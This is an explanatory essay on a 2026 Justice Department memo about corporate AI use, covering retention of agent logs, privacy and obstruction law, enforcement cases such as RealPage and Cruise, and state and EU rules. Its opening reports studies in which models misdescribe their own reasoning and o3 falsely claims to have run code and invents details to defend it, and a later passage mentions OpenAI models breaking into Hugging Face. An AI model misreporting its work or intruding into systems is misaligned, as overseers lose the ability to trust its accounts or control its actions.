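Anthropic researchers compared a model's explanation with its internal processing in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by estimating the sum along one path while working out the last digit along another. When asked how it got 95, the model described the standard school method of carrying the one. It had apparently learned how people explain addition separately from how to add.

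The reasoning a model writes before it acts is better evidence, because nobody has yet asked it to justify anything, but it can leave out important factors. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Lee and Park found a similar gap in pricing agents. Some providers also give customers only a summary of the reasoning, so the furniture maker may never have had the full version.

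Models can also be wrong about whether they did something at all. The research group Transluce tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 in 2025 and found that it often claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so. When users questioned these claims, it sometimes invented further details to defend them.

These models are old, and there is some evidence that models can report on their own internal states. In a later Anthropic experiment, researchers inserted a concept into Claude Opus 4.1's processing, and the model noticed it about 20% of the time. The result is scientifically interesting, but the rate is too low for a model's account of itself to serve as reliable testimony. An investigator can reasonably use an agent's explanation as a lead. If the agent says it relied on a spreadsheet, for instance, the investigator can find the spreadsheet and check the tool calls to see whether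 the agent opened it.

### How zero data retention works

When the furniture maker's agent uses a rented model, it sends a prompt to the provider's servers and gets an output back. Providers often keep a copy for a while to look for misuse. OpenAI keeps such logs for up to 30 days by default. Under zero data retention, the provider does not store the prompt or the output after responding.

Companies have decent reasons to want AI providers not to retain their data. Prompts may contain patients' records, unreleased financial results or a client's legal secrets, and zero retention leaves hackers one fewer copy to steal. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that letting a provider retain sensitive content conflicts with many organizations' security obligations or their promises to the people they serve. Ergun argues in *Nothing to Preserve, Nothing to Waive*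 that law firms should insist on zero retention for client work to protect both competitive intelligence and attorney-client privilege.

The name is somewhat misleading because there are many exceptions. The table combines OpenAI's documentation with Anthropic's *API and data retention*, both as of November 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Most advanced models** | Fable and Mythos models from version 5 to 5.2 require 30-day retention unless Anthropic authorizes an exception | OpenAI can make a model ineligible for a particular customer after written notice |
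| **Agents hosted by the provider** | Transcripts remain until the customer deletes them | Stored data remains until the customer deletes it |
| **Suspicious content** | Anthropic may keep flagged prompts and outputs for up to two years | OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review |
| **Outside tools and services** | Not covered | Subject to the third party's own policy |

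Anthropic may also keep data when the law requires it. Retention also varies widely among its products. By default, it stores transcripts of some sessions on employees' own machines, in apps such as Claude Code, for six years. A company could therefore have a six-year record of a programmer making a minor correction but no provider record of an agent that spends $180,000.

Data retention rules have changed quickly. Anthropic introduced its 30-day requirement with Fable 5 this summer. In August OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns of misuse across related requests. The system sends OpenAI only a narrow safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Two weeks later Anthropic said it would eventually offer comparable privacy protections, according to Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention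 Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026). That headline was premature, since Anthropic's documentation still listed the requirement for those models in late November.

A company that tells prosecutors "our provider keeps nothing" may therefore be wrong, and should check before saying so. It would also be unwise to rely on the exceptions to preserve its records. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring federal charges, so even an ordinary 30-day log will usually have been deleted by the time anyone needs it.

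This makes the choice of zero retention less important than it seems. Zero retention governs the provider's copy, and the customer can still keep its own. Under Private Safety Processing, customers with zero retention must set up storage they control. When prosecutors ask whether the choice was reasonable, the answer should depend mostly on what else the company kept. An order history is probably enough for printer paper, but the furniture maker would struggle to defend zero retention if it had no log of its own.

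### Privacy law and what to keep

A company could respond to the fifth principle by recording everything and keeping the records indefinitely. Storage is cheap. If each of the agent's 1,000 monthly emails produces 50 kilobytes of logs, five years of logs would total about 3 gigabytes.

Privacy law is the bigger obstacle. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation bars companies from collecting more personal data than they need for a stated purpose, or keeping it longer than necessary. Violations can bring fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. California's privacy law also limits retention to what is reasonably necessary. A large archive of prompts is also an attractive target for hackers.

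The memo would not be a good reason to ignore these rules. European law lets companies process personal data to meet a legal obligation, but the obligation must come from EU or member state law, and the memo creates no legal obligation even in the United States. A company would probably have to rely on its legitimate interest in being able to investigate misconduct, and show that this outweighs the interests of the people whose data is in the logs. Robinson suggests watching how prosecutors treat retention choices made for privacy reasons. A prosecutor who penalized a company for obeying European law would put it in an impossible position, but a company shouldn't be able to use privacy to justify having no records at all.

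The conflict is smaller in practice than in principle, because much of what an investigator needs is not very personal. The furniture maker could keep three kinds of record for different lengths of time:

- **For several years:** every version of the agent's instructions and permissions, and a log of each action with the time, model version, supplier, amount, alerts and approvals.
- **For perhaps a year:** the full text of negotiations over large orders and of anything the monitoring software flagged.
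- **For a few weeks:** everything else, after which the system deletes it automatically unless someone has reported a problem.

The hospital's billing prompts are much more sensitive, but the hospital already has to keep patients' records. Its AI log could therefore store a patient's record number, the code the software suggested and the name of the employee who accepted it, without copying the diagnosis. The log should also identify the version of the record the software processed, since doctors may add to the record later.

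Anthropic can export a trace of each step of an agent's work to a storage service the customer chooses, and a customer that hosts its own agents stores the transcripts itself. Somebody has to set up either arrangement before the agent starts work.

The federal government uses a narrower standard for its own agencies. According to the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. Whether the material counts as a record depends on the circumstances, such as whether the agency relies on it in a decision or circulates it to others. The test does not bind companies, but it is a sensible way to decide which logs to keep long term.

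### Optional records, preservation duties and obstruction

The memo does not prescribe a recordkeeping procedure, so the furniture maker would not violate it by deleting its AI agent's logs after 30 days. However, a prosecutor might judge the company's compliance program less favorably as a result.

Other rules may require a company to keep those logs. Securities brokers, for instance, must keep business communications for at least three years. It is often unclear when such rules cover chatbot exchanges and agent activity. *AI compliance* (Diana, Craparo and colleagues, 2026) discusses this question for financial firms and other regulated businesses.

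Any company also has a duty to preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. If the mill's lawyer writes in March to complain about the false offer, the furniture maker has to suspend the 30-day deletion for the relevant logs and ask its vendor to do the same. It should also save the agent's instructions before anyone changes them. A grand jury subpoena creates a separate duty to produce what it covers. Prosecutors who ask whether a company can preserve evidence after an investigation begins want to know whether it could do these things quickly, perhaps while the agent is still running and overwriting its own files.

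Losing data by accident has limited consequences in federal civil cases. According to Sidley's summary of Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice" when lost data harms the other side. Harsher sanctions, such as telling jurors to assume that the data was unfavorable, require a finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence. A federal court in Illinois stressed in *Hernandez v. DiBiaso* (2026) that failing to preserve evidence does not by itself establish that intent, according to EDRM's *Plaintiff Sold Her Cell Phone After Litigation Commenced* (2026).

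Under 18 U.S.C. 1519, destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years. Prosecutors must prove that someone knowingly destroyed, altered, concealed or falsified a record and intended to impede or influence a federal matter. The investigation does not have to have started, because the statute also covers acts "in relation to or contemplation of" one. If a manager hears that the mill has called the FBI and then wipes the agent's logs or has an AI system write backdated approvals, the manager could be guilty even before a subpoena arrives.

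Deleting records under a routine retention policy is different. In *Arthur Andersen v. United States* (2005), which concerned a related statute, the Supreme Court reversed the accounting firm's conviction for shredding documents about its client Enron. The Court observed that companies commonly have retention policies partly to keep information from others, including the government, and that telling employees to follow a valid policy is ordinarily not wrongful.

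Switching to zero retention after trouble starts is a harder case. Preventing new records is not clearly the same as destroying existing ones, but the timing would look terrible. The closest recent comparison is the litigation over the merger of World Wrestling Entertainment, in which participants in the deal changed their retention settings on Signal, a messaging app with disappearing messages, after being instructed to preserve evidence (Richards, Layton & Finger, *From Signal to ChatGPT*, 2026). In May 2026 a Delaware judge found that the controlling stockholder and senior officers had destroyed messages at least recklessly, and imposed sanctions (Tosch Hoggatt, Goudiss and Hoschander, *Court of Chancery Imposes Sanctions for Spoliation of Signal Messages*). Delaware's civil rule punishes recklessness more severely than the federal one.

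### Court rulings on AI chat logs

The best-known order on AI logs came from the *New York Times*' copyright suit against OpenAI. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations users had asked it to delete. OpenAI called this an "overreach", according to Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. He considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete their chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyrights, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). TechRound reports that an order Wang signed in October ended the duty to save new logs as of 26 September 2025.

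The order gave companies another reason to choose zero retention. OpenAI said the order did not affect business customers with that arrangement, whereas the company had to keep ordinary users' deleted chats because of a lawsuit that did not involve them. A court can stop a provider from deleting logs, but it cannot recover logs the provider never stored.

In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymized ChatGPT logs despite privacy concerns. She found that OpenAI had not explained how this put users' privacy at risk given the court's protective order, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports. She confirmed the decision in December. K&L Gates' *Is AI Generated Content Discoverable* (2026) treats it as the defining ruling so far and concludes that the traditional rules of evidence-gathering apply to AI data.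 In practice, privacy is more likely to affect how a company hands over its logs than whether it has to.

Two 2026 cases involved evidence closer to what a federal prosecutor would look for. In *Fortis Advisors v. Krafton*, a dispute over the purchase of a video game studio, the evidence included requests by the buyer's chief executive for ChatGPT's help avoiding a large payment to the studio's former owners. In *United States v. Heppner*, a criminal fraud case, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect documents the defendant had written with Claude and later shared with defense lawyers. People tend to be frank with chatbots, so a manager's prompts may be the best available evidence of what the manager knew and wanted.

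Deleting such logs can be worse than whatever they contain. In *Miller v. Regions Bank* (2026), a lawyer filed a brief with citations that an AI had made up, then deleted the ChatGPT logs to hide how it had happened. A federal court in Alabama suspended the lawyer, according to Exterro's *E-discovery Case Law Alerts*, which notes that courts are often lenient about technology mistakes when lawyers admit them.

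## How existing federal law has been applied to companies' use of AI

The memo relies on Blanche's view that existing law already covers misconduct involving AI. In September 2026, Blanche rejected the idea of new AI laws, saying "We don't need it", according to *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws* (Charles, 2026).

Past cases support this view fairly well when a person lied about AI or used it to break the law, but much less when an AI system did something nobody chose. The table lists five cases, three of which began before the current administration took office.

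| Case | Conduct | Law | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nate's founder** | Allegedly told investors that AI ran a shopping app when people did the work | Securities fraud and wire fraud | Indicted in 2025, with no known verdict |
| **Troy Health** | Used AI and automation software to enroll people in insurance without their consent | Health care fraud and identity theft | Admitted the scheme in a 2025 non-prosecution agreement |
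| **RealPage** | Allegedly used competing landlords' confidential data to recommend rents | Sherman Act (civil) | Settled with the federal government, while state claims continue |
| **Meta** | Allegedly let algorithms discriminate when showing housing ads | Fair Housing Act (civil) | Settled in 2022 |
| **Cruise** | Left key facts out of a report on a crash involving its driverless taxi | Falsifying records in a federal investigation | Admitted the offense in a 2024 deferred prosecution agreement |

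### Lying about what AI can do

Albert Saniger founded Nate in about 2018. A user who found a pair of sneakers online could tap one button in its app, and AI would supposedly choose the size, enter the address and pay. Saniger raised more than $40 million from investors. He told them that the app worked "without human intervention", except in a few unusual cases, according to the Department of Justice's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*. Prosecutors allege that the automation rate was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors at a call center in the Philippines completed purchases by hand.

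In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York announced charges of securities fraud and wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) filed a parallel civil suit. No plea, trial or verdict is publicly known as of early December 2026, so these remain allegations.

Prosecutors accuse Saniger of lying to investors, and the charges would be much the same if his claims had been about something other than AI. To convict him, they have to prove that the claims were false and that he knew it. As evidence that he knew, they say he restricted access to a dashboard that displayed the automation rate and told employees to keep the figure secret.

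Such cases are harder when the technology partly works. If Nate's AI had completed 70% of purchases, the two sides would probably argue about how unusual the other 30% were. A jury might treat an even vaguer phrase, such as "AI-powered", as ordinary sales talk.

The indictment charges Saniger, not the company, but the SEC has brought similar cases against firms. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle claims that they had misled people about their use of AI.

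### Using AI to commit a familiar offense

In November 2026, a federal judge sent a Florida man to prison for using AI cloning software to impersonate a popular online streamer (Phillips, 2026, *Florida man who used AI to impersonate popular online streamer*). The victims had created a memecoin, a cryptocurrency based on an internet joke, and lost about $260,000 in a fake endorsement deal. The software presumably made the impersonation more convincing, but impersonating someone to get money was already fraud.

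Troy Health, a North Carolina company that sells private Medicare plans, is the closest corporate example. Between October 2020 and December 2022, it used AI and automation software to unlawfully obtain people's Medicare information and enroll them without their consent, according to Becker's *North Carolina Medicare Advantage plan settles with DOJ over identity theft scheme*. Troy also made unsolicited sales calls in which it falsely claimed to represent people's healthcare providers.

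Troy signed a non-prosecution agreement in August 2025 and avoided an outside monitor. It paid about $1.43 million, which prosecutors had reduced because the company could not afford more, according to WilmerHale's *DOJ Health Care Fraud Unit Announces First Enforcement Action* (2025). Prosecutors acknowledged that Troy had reported early to the agency that runs Medicare, but they gave it no credit for voluntary self-disclosure. This suggests that reporting to a regulator may not count as disclosure to the Justice Department.

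Giampetruzzi, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *First Healthcare Non-Prosecution Agreement Under Revised DOJ Corporate Enforcement Policy*, call this the first such healthcare settlement over misconduct that AI facilitated. The legal question was easy, however, because enrolling people without their consent would also have been illegal if employees had done it more slowly with paper forms. Because Troy admitted the scheme, no court had to decide whether the software had gone beyond what people at the company intended.

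An older case more closely resembles the example of the hospital with the faulty billing software. Practice Fusion, which sold electronic health records software to doctors' offices, took payments from an opioid maker in return for designing on-screen alerts that encouraged doctors to prescribe more opioids. In January 2020 the company agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil cases, including claims under the False Claims Act. The alerts were much simpler than a modern AI system, but a drug company could pay a vendor to bias a medical chatbot in the same way, and the same laws would apply.

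### RealPage and shared pricing software

Existing law is harder to apply to price-fixing, because software can help competitors coordinate prices with less of the direct communication they used to need. Some cases are still simple. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty to fixing prices with other sellers. The sellers had agreed on the plan themselves and used pricing algorithms to carry it out.

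RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Two of its products, AI Revenue Management and YieldStar, used confidential data from competing landlords, including signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy, according to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025). In AI Revenue Management, one model predicted how likely a renter was to apply for an apartment, and two others predicted whether a tenant would renew a lease. The software used these predictions to estimate supply and demand at each building and suggest a rent.

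Confidential data matters because uncertainty about competitors' prices tends to keep prices down. A landlord who has ten empty apartments and does not know what the building next door is really charging may cut the rent for fear of losing tenants to it. Software that uses the rents the neighbor's tenants agreed to last week removes much of that fear.

The federal government and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property managers as defendants in January 2025. They alleged that the companies had unlawfully agreed to share sensitive information and had also agreed to use software that aligned their prices. Each landlord had its own contract with RealPage, so the allegation that the landlords knew what the software was designed to do helped the government's case. The complaint also described "guardrails" in the software that tended to push rents above the competitive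 level, and meetings where competing landlords discussed pricing strategy.

RealPage reasonably replied that landlords did not have to follow its suggestions (Fortune, 2025), but a recommendation can raise prices even if landlords sometimes reject it.

The parties filed a proposed settlement in November 2025. Its main terms are unusually technical:

- When the software suggests a rent, it cannot use competing landlords' nonpublic data, apart from narrow exceptions.
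- RealPage can train its models on nonpublic data only if the data is at least 12 months old and does not come from an active lease.
- Landlords must be free to reject a suggested price, and any landlord that accepts prices automatically must choose its own settings.
- Limits on price changes must be symmetrical, so the software could not let a rent rise by 5% but fall by only 1%.
- An outside monitor will check compliance for three years, and the government can extend this by up to 18 months.

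RealPage paid the federal government no damages and admitted no wrongdoing in its antitrust settlement with the Justice Department. A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026, according to *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026).

The Justice Department applied the Sherman Act's 1890 ban on agreements in restraint of trade to RealPage's product and produced a rule about 12-month-old data that the statute does not contain. This is good evidence that old statutes can be adapted to AI. The terms bind only RealPage, but other companies can learn from them. Paul, Weiss warns that the legal risk increases if software applies its prices automatically and the user cannot override them. That is awkward for companies using AI agents, since they often use agents so that no person has to approve each price.

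Willow Bridge, one of the six property managers, reached a proposed settlement with the department in July 2026. RealPage has argued that its federal settlement leaves the states with nothing to sue over, and the states have asked the court to reject that argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

Renters recovered much more money through their own class action against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. A federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in October 2026 (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). According to the official notice to renters on Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)* website, the court has not decided who was right.

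Plaintiffs have also lost cases about pricing software. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected a claim against hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that had licensed the same pricing program. The hotels could ignore the program's recommendations, and the claim did not depend on the program pooling their confidential data. Competitors can therefore use the same software without breaking antitrust law, at least in the western states the court covers. Neither dispute involved separate pricing agents that learn to keep prices high without sharing data.

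### When nobody chose what the AI did

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi also hit the pedestrian and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet. There is no suggestion that anyone at Cruise wanted this to happen.

Federal prosecutors charged Cruise with giving federal safety regulators a report that left out the dragging, not with the dragging itself. Cruise admitted the offense in November 2024 and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The same law, 18 U.S.C. 1519, would apply to the furniture maker's manager who wiped an agent's logs.

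Charges for covering up harm could become a common way to apply existing law to surprising AI behavior. Prosecutors may be unable to prove that anyone intended the harm, but they can often prove what people wrote about it afterwards. These charges would not apply to a company that caused the same harm and reported it honestly.

The OpenAI and Anthropic intrusions are the most obvious 2026 examples of AI systems acting in ways nobody seems to have chosen. They have led to no publicly known federal charges. Amazon's private suit against Perplexity also concerns acts carried out by an AI agent, but Perplexity had built the agent to do them.

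Existing law works better when a statute does not require proof of intent. In 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act over the algorithms that helped determine which Facebook users saw housing ads. The government alleged that the algorithms relied partly on characteristics the Act protects, such as race and sex. Meta settled, paid the maximum penalty of $115,054 and agreed to court-supervised changes in how it delivered the ads.

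The government accused Meta of intentional discrimination and also argued that its system had an unlawful discriminatory effect. Under the second theory, known as disparate impact, the government did not have to prove that any engineer wanted fewer Black users to see an apartment ad. This makes the theory better suited than most federal law to AI systems whose designers did not foresee the results.

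The current administration has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact liability. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give it low priority. Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, but they usually have less money and less access to a company's records than the Justice Department does.

### How much courts have decided

None of the five cases in the table has produced a trial verdict. Saniger's case is unresolved, and the other four led to agreements with the federal government. In RealPage's case, the Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) records that both sides consented to it without testimony, a trial or a ruling on any issue of fact or law.

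A settlement is weaker evidence about the law than a verdict because no judge or jury has to decide whether the government's theory was correct. Companies settle for many reasons, including to avoid legal fees and bad publicity, and the government may accept modest terms because it doubts it would win.

The lack of verdicts hardly matters for lies about AI, because juries have plenty of experience with exaggerated claims about technology. In 2022, for example, a jury convicted Elizabeth Holmes of defrauding investors in Theranos, whose blood tests did not work as she claimed. There is also little doubt about how the law applies to using AI to enroll people in insurance without their consent. The lack of verdicts matters more for pricing software, because companies need to know how much data they can share before using an ordinary product becomes a conspiracy. It matters even more for harm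 that nobody intended, because prosecutors have little to guide them beyond cases about humans and older machines.

### The 2024 joint statement

Before Blanche, other federal officials had argued that existing law covers AI. On 4 April 2024, during the Biden administration, the Justice Department and eight other agencies said in the *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024) that their legal powers apply to automated systems "just as they apply to other practices".

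The agencies were mostly worried about people on the receiving end of automated decisions, such as someone refused a job, a loan or an apartment. They described three sources of discrimination:

- **Data:** a system may learn from unrepresentative or biased records.
- **Opacity:** even the developer may not know why a system reached a decision, which makes unfairness hard to detect.
- **Design and use:** a developer may misunderstand the setting in which a customer will use the system.

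The statement also gave examples of enforcement. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had told lenders that they must give specific reasons for refusing credit, however complex their software. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had made companies destroy algorithms trained on data they should not have collected. The Justice Department had told a court that the Fair Housing Act applies to software that screens tenants. Crime received less attention, although the department said its Consumer Protection Branch was leading efforts to prosecute AI-enabled scams.

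The 2026 memo starts from the same legal premise but deals mainly with criminal investigations of companies. It covers who was responsible for a system, what the system was allowed to do, and whether the records are reliable. The Department of Justice did not mention discrimination when it announced the memo. The 2024 statement explains that a lender must be able to say why its software refused an applicant, while the memo contains much more about how prosecutors might assess the lender's controls after a crime.

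A copy of the 2024 statement was still on the Justice Department's website in September 2026, but it is unclear whether all nine agencies still endorse it. Withdrawing it would not change the law, because it described existing statutes and created no new rules. Policy, however, has changed a great deal. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which signed the statement, took its AI guidance off its website in January 2025, and the Justice Department broke up its Consumer Protection Branch later that year.

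The statement is therefore still a decent guide to what many federal statutes cover, but it is of little use for predicting what federal officials will pursue. The memo could also become a poor predictor of enforcement under a later Attorney General. Companies and victims need to know both whether existing law covers a particular misuse of AI and whether anyone intends to enforce it.

### The refused antitrust exemption

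AI developers approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption from antitrust liability so that they could coordinate a slowdown in AI development, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration rejected the idea in October 2026. In business slang, a "moat" is anything that protects an established company from competitors.

The developers have a real legal problem because antitrust law usually disfavors agreements among competitors to sell less or to delay better products. If four AI companies all postponed their next models by six months, customers would wait longer and none of the four would fall behind the others, whether the companies were worried about safety or wanted to avoid expensive competition.

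A safety motive may be a weak defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because the Sherman Act does not let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful. AI companies could try to argue that a short delay aimed at a specific danger is different, but the precedent is clearly unhelpful to them.

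In September 2026 a private antitrust suit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). A Justice Department promise not to sue over a slowdown would not stop subscribers or state attorneys general from suing. The companies would need an act of Congress for reliable protection.

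The best argument for an antitrust exemption is that each company might be willing to slow down but afraid that the others would not, a problem no company can solve alone. Critics doubt that the companies are sincere. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson questioned why they were asking for more safety regulation while seeking protection from antitrust law. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse, but they propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides real leadership.

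A slowdown might reduce a serious danger and also protect the largest companies from newer competitors, so both sides could be partly right. A broad exemption would make these effects hard to separate, because the companies would have less need to justify each agreement. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asks contributors to consider the narrower possibility that existing antitrust principles can already identify genuine and limited safety cooperation.

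Some cooperation between AI companies probably needs no antitrust exemption. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. By the same reasoning, AI companies could probably warn each other about a way to bypass a model's safeguards, provided they did not also discuss prices or release dates. For a more ambitious plan, they could ask the Antitrust Division for a business review letter, in which the Division states whether it currently intends to challenge a specific proposal.

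## What it means that the department will not be a general regulator

The Justice Department will not be a "general regulator" of AI, a role like the one the Federal Aviation Administration has for aircraft. A manufacturer needs the FAA's approval before selling a new airliner, and no federal agency has an equivalent role for AI.

The memo's other disclaimers fit this position, since it imposes no legal duties or particular controls and the SI Task Force may revise it.

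### What the department could and could not have done

By declining to write binding rules, the department is mostly acknowledging limits that already existed. Only Congress can create a federal crime. The Supreme Court settled this in *United States v. Hudson and Goodwin* (1812), when it threw out the prosecution of two Connecticut newspaper editors for libeling the president and Congress because no statute made that a crime. A federal agency also needs authority from Congress to write binding rules for an industry.

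The Justice Department has that authority in a few areas. In 2025, using emergency powers that Congress gave the president, it began enforcing a rule that restricts transfers of Americans' sensitive personal data to China and five other countries. Some companies covered by the rule must have a compliance program, commission annual audits and keep records for ten years. Congress has not passed a comparable statute for AI in general.

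Department policy also bars officials from using guidance documents to impose new requirements on people outside the executive branch. Pam Bondi, then Attorney General, reinstated that ban in February 2025. The disclaimers in Blanche's memo are probably there partly to comply with it.

Companies cannot enforce the memo either, because it is internal guidance. Blanche made the same point about corporate enforcement policies in a December 2025 speech (Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Deputy Attorney General's Keynote Address at ACI Conference* (2025)). Courts rarely give defendants a remedy when officials break internal rules. In *United States v. Caceres* (1979), the Supreme Court let prosecutors use recordings that a tax agent had made without the approval his agency's manual required. Similarly, a company could not expect a judge to dismiss an indictment because a prosecutor had ignored the memo's principle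 on delegation.

The department still made choices. Blanche could have asked Congress for the power to set rules instead of rejecting new AI laws in September (Bacall 2026, *AG Blanche rejects calls for new AI laws*). The department could also have used the memo to recommend specific practices, such as a minimum retention period for an agent's logs, without making them binding. It can still impose technical rules on one company at a time through settlements, as it did with RealPage.

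Blanche had taken a similar position on cryptocurrency. In an April 2025 memo, he stated as Deputy Attorney General that the department "is not a digital assets regulator". He also limited the cases prosecutors could bring, according to a law firm's summary on Columbia Law School's corporate law blog. For example, he told them not to pursue cryptocurrency exchanges for crimes their users committed. Neither Robinson nor Smalley reports any similar limit in the AI memo, so the decision not to regulate AI does not seem to rule out prosecuting companies that misuse it.

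### How the memo compares with state and EU law

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced models. California's is in force, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act is much broader, but the table covers only its rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The New York figures are from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the Illinois audit rule from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), and the EU penalties from The Next Web.

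| | Who is covered | Duties before any harm | Incident reports | Outside audits | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Justice Department memo** | Any company that develops, deploys or uses AI | None | Voluntary, though prompt reporting earns credit | Voluntary | None of its own |
| **California SB 53** | Frontier developers, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Not required | Up to $1 million per violation |
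| **New York RAISE Act** | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework | Within 72 hours | Not required | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
| **Illinois SB 315** | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework | Critical incidents, to the state | Annual, from 2028 | Civil penalties |
| **EU AI Act** | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties for the most powerful | Document the model, and for the most powerful, test for serious risks and reduce them | Without undue delay, for the most powerful models | Not routine, but the European Commission can evaluate models | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

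The memo covers far more companies than the three state laws do, but it does not require those companies to do anything. The state laws bind only a small number of developers, so they do not cover a hospital that uses AI billing software or a furniture maker that uses an AI purchasing agent. The EU Act covers some ordinary businesses through other provisions. For instance, a company that uses AI to rank job applicants in Europe will have to arrange human oversight once the rules on high-risk uses apply.

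The state laws make it easier to act against the companies they cover without proving intent. For example, California can fine a large developer that doesn't follow the safety framework it published, while a federal hacking charge would require proof that someone meant to break in.

Rules written in advance can still miss important cases. California's law was in force when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, but its reporting rules do not clearly cover incidents that are neither deadly nor seriously damaging, according to MLex (2026). For example, a loss of control is reportable under the law only if it results in death or bodily injury.

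### Federal action against state AI laws

The department has declined to regulate AI itself, but it has gone to court against states that do. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI. The order did not override any state law, as Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* explains. It directed agencies to take steps that might weaken such laws, including lawsuits, new guidance on federal statutes and conditions on federal funding. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a federal statute can override a state one, but an executive order alone cannot, according to Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War*.

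On 9 January 2026 Bondi set up an AI Litigation Task Force, separate from the SI Task Force, to challenge state AI laws in court. The memo that created it, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), quotes Trump's complaint that state regulation creates "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that is especially hard on start-ups. The Commerce Department was supposed to identify "onerous" state laws for the task force by 11 March, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

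Colorado was an obvious target because Trump's order had specifically criticized its law. The law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" when developing or deploying AI for important decisions, such as hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April, before the law was due to take effect on 30 June, and the department joined the case on 24 April.

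The department argued that Colorado's law violated the Equal Protection Clause by both compelling and authorizing discrimination, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. The department said the law compels discrimination because it covers unequal results, so a developer whose hiring system rejects more applicants of one race might have to take race into account to even out the numbers. It said the law authorizes discrimination by exempting efforts to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination. Harmeet Dhillon, an assistant attorney general, said such laws make companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology".

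Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI for the time being (Jenner & Block, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*) and had repealed it by July (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). The legislature had already postponed the law once in 2025, so the lawsuit was not the only pressure. The repeal probably leaves the department's constitutional argument undecided. The administration nevertheless used Colorado's law as an example in a July proposal against state AI laws that it considers ideological.

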